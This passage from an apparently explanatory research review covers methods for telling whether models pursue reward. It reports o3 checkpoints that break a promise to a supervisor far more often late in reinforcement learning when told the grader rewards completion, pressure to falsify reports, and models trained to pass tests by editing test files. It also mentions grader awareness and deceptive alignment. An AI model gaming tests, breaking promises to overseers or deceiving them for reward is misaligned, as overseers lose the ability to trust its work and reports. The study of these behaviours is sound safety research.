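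To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the model trained to please the user, which leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original model also favoured the grader.

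They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, rose during the run, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

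The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. In the documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
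| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents had not made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. In a second test, where the model was pressured to falsify official reports, the gap was also small early in the run and large late in the run.

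Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than those methods.

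This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks earns reward, but it comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents. The method also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment.

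### Beliefs about reward and false rewards

Reversing a bandit player's reward display and changing a model's beliefs about its grader both separate two quantities that ordinary training keeps together, so the experimenter can see which one behaviour follows. Changing beliefs is better at distinguishing a system that pursues a signal from one that only trusts it. The documents tell the model both what its developers want and what the grader rewards, so a model that still follows the grader can't easily be mistaking the grader's rewards for what its developers want.

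A weakness of the belief method is that it changes the model's weights. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of documents, and the researchers have to assume that this training alters only the intended beliefs. Reversing a display, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged. The belief method also involves no trial and error, since the model acts on what it has read about rewards and does not learn from rewards during the test. It therefore provides evidence about a learned system's objective, but not about in-context reinforcement learning.

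The gap in self-knowledge is narrower for large models. In tests for reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned it. Such models meet part of one condition for deceptive alignment, but none of this shows that they have goals extending across weight updates.

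### An experiment that combines the methods

A feasible next step would be an experiment with a proxy whose reliability researchers can set, a false reward display, and edits to the network's hidden state. The task is a two-armed bandit in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The proxy is a lamp that lights up over one arm at the start of each trial and marks the better arm with probability q. The recurrent network receives the lamp, its last action and its reward display as input. A network as small as those of 2016 would be enough, so a laboratory could train hundreds with different values of q.

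q determines how much a network gains by learning from reward. If q is 0.99, a network that always pulls the lit arm earns 0.892 per pull, and knowing the better arm for certain would raise this only to 0.9. If q is 0.75, always pulling the lit arm earns 0.7, so training should discourage this strategy much more strongly.

An ideal player treats the lamp as evidence. When q is 0.99, it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the lit arm is better, and each failure on that arm divides the odds by 9. After three failures in a row, the odds are 99/9³, or about 0.14, so it switches arms. A network that pursues the lamp regardless of reward keeps choosing the lit arm.

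After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and look in the hidden state for a running total of the reward evidence and a record of which arm is lit. They would then run four tests. In the last two, the display is accurate, the lamp marks the better arm, and the edit comes before the first pull. The predictions assume near-ideal play by networks trained with q at 0.99. "Failures" means consecutive failures.

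| Test | Uses the lamp as evidence | Pursues the lamp | Uses reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp marks the worse arm | Leaves the lit arm after 3 failures | Stays on the lit arm | Settles on the better arm |
| Lamp is right, display reversed | Leaves after 3 displayed failures and settles on the worse arm | Stays on the lit arm | Settles on the worse arm |
| Total edited to add 3 successes for the unlit arm | Tries the unlit arm and returns after 1 failure | No change | Tries the unlit arm and leaves after 4 failures |
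| Lamp record switched to the other arm | Tries the other arm and returns after 3 failures | Goes to the other arm and stays | No change |

Editing the running total guards against the problem found in chess. A probe might also find the total in a network that pursues the lamp, but changing the total there would not affect the network's choice. If the edit does change the choice, the number of failures needed to undo that change shows whether the network treats the new total as evidence.

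Researchers could use the same networks to test whether old goals persist. They could train some with a perfectly reliable lamp and then continue training with q at 0.75, where an ideal player leaves the lit arm after one failure. If these networks keep choosing the lit arm for longer after it fails than networks trained only at 0.75, the first stage has left a preference for the lamp that the second did not remove.

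The bandit version can't distinguish a model that pursues the displayed number from one that trusts it as a measure of the payoff. Researchers could give a language model trained across attempts a version that borrows the contrast between authorities without changing any weights. They would add a maintenance log to the model's context, recording that the display now shows the opposite of the payoff. A model that pursues the payoff should read the display in reverse and settle on the better arm, while one that pursues the displayed number should settle on the worse arm. They would also need to check that the model can use such a log, for example by giving it one about a faulty thermometer and asking for the true temperature. The model might still recognise the test, which is the problem that led Højmark and colleagues to put the beliefs used in their test into the model's weights.
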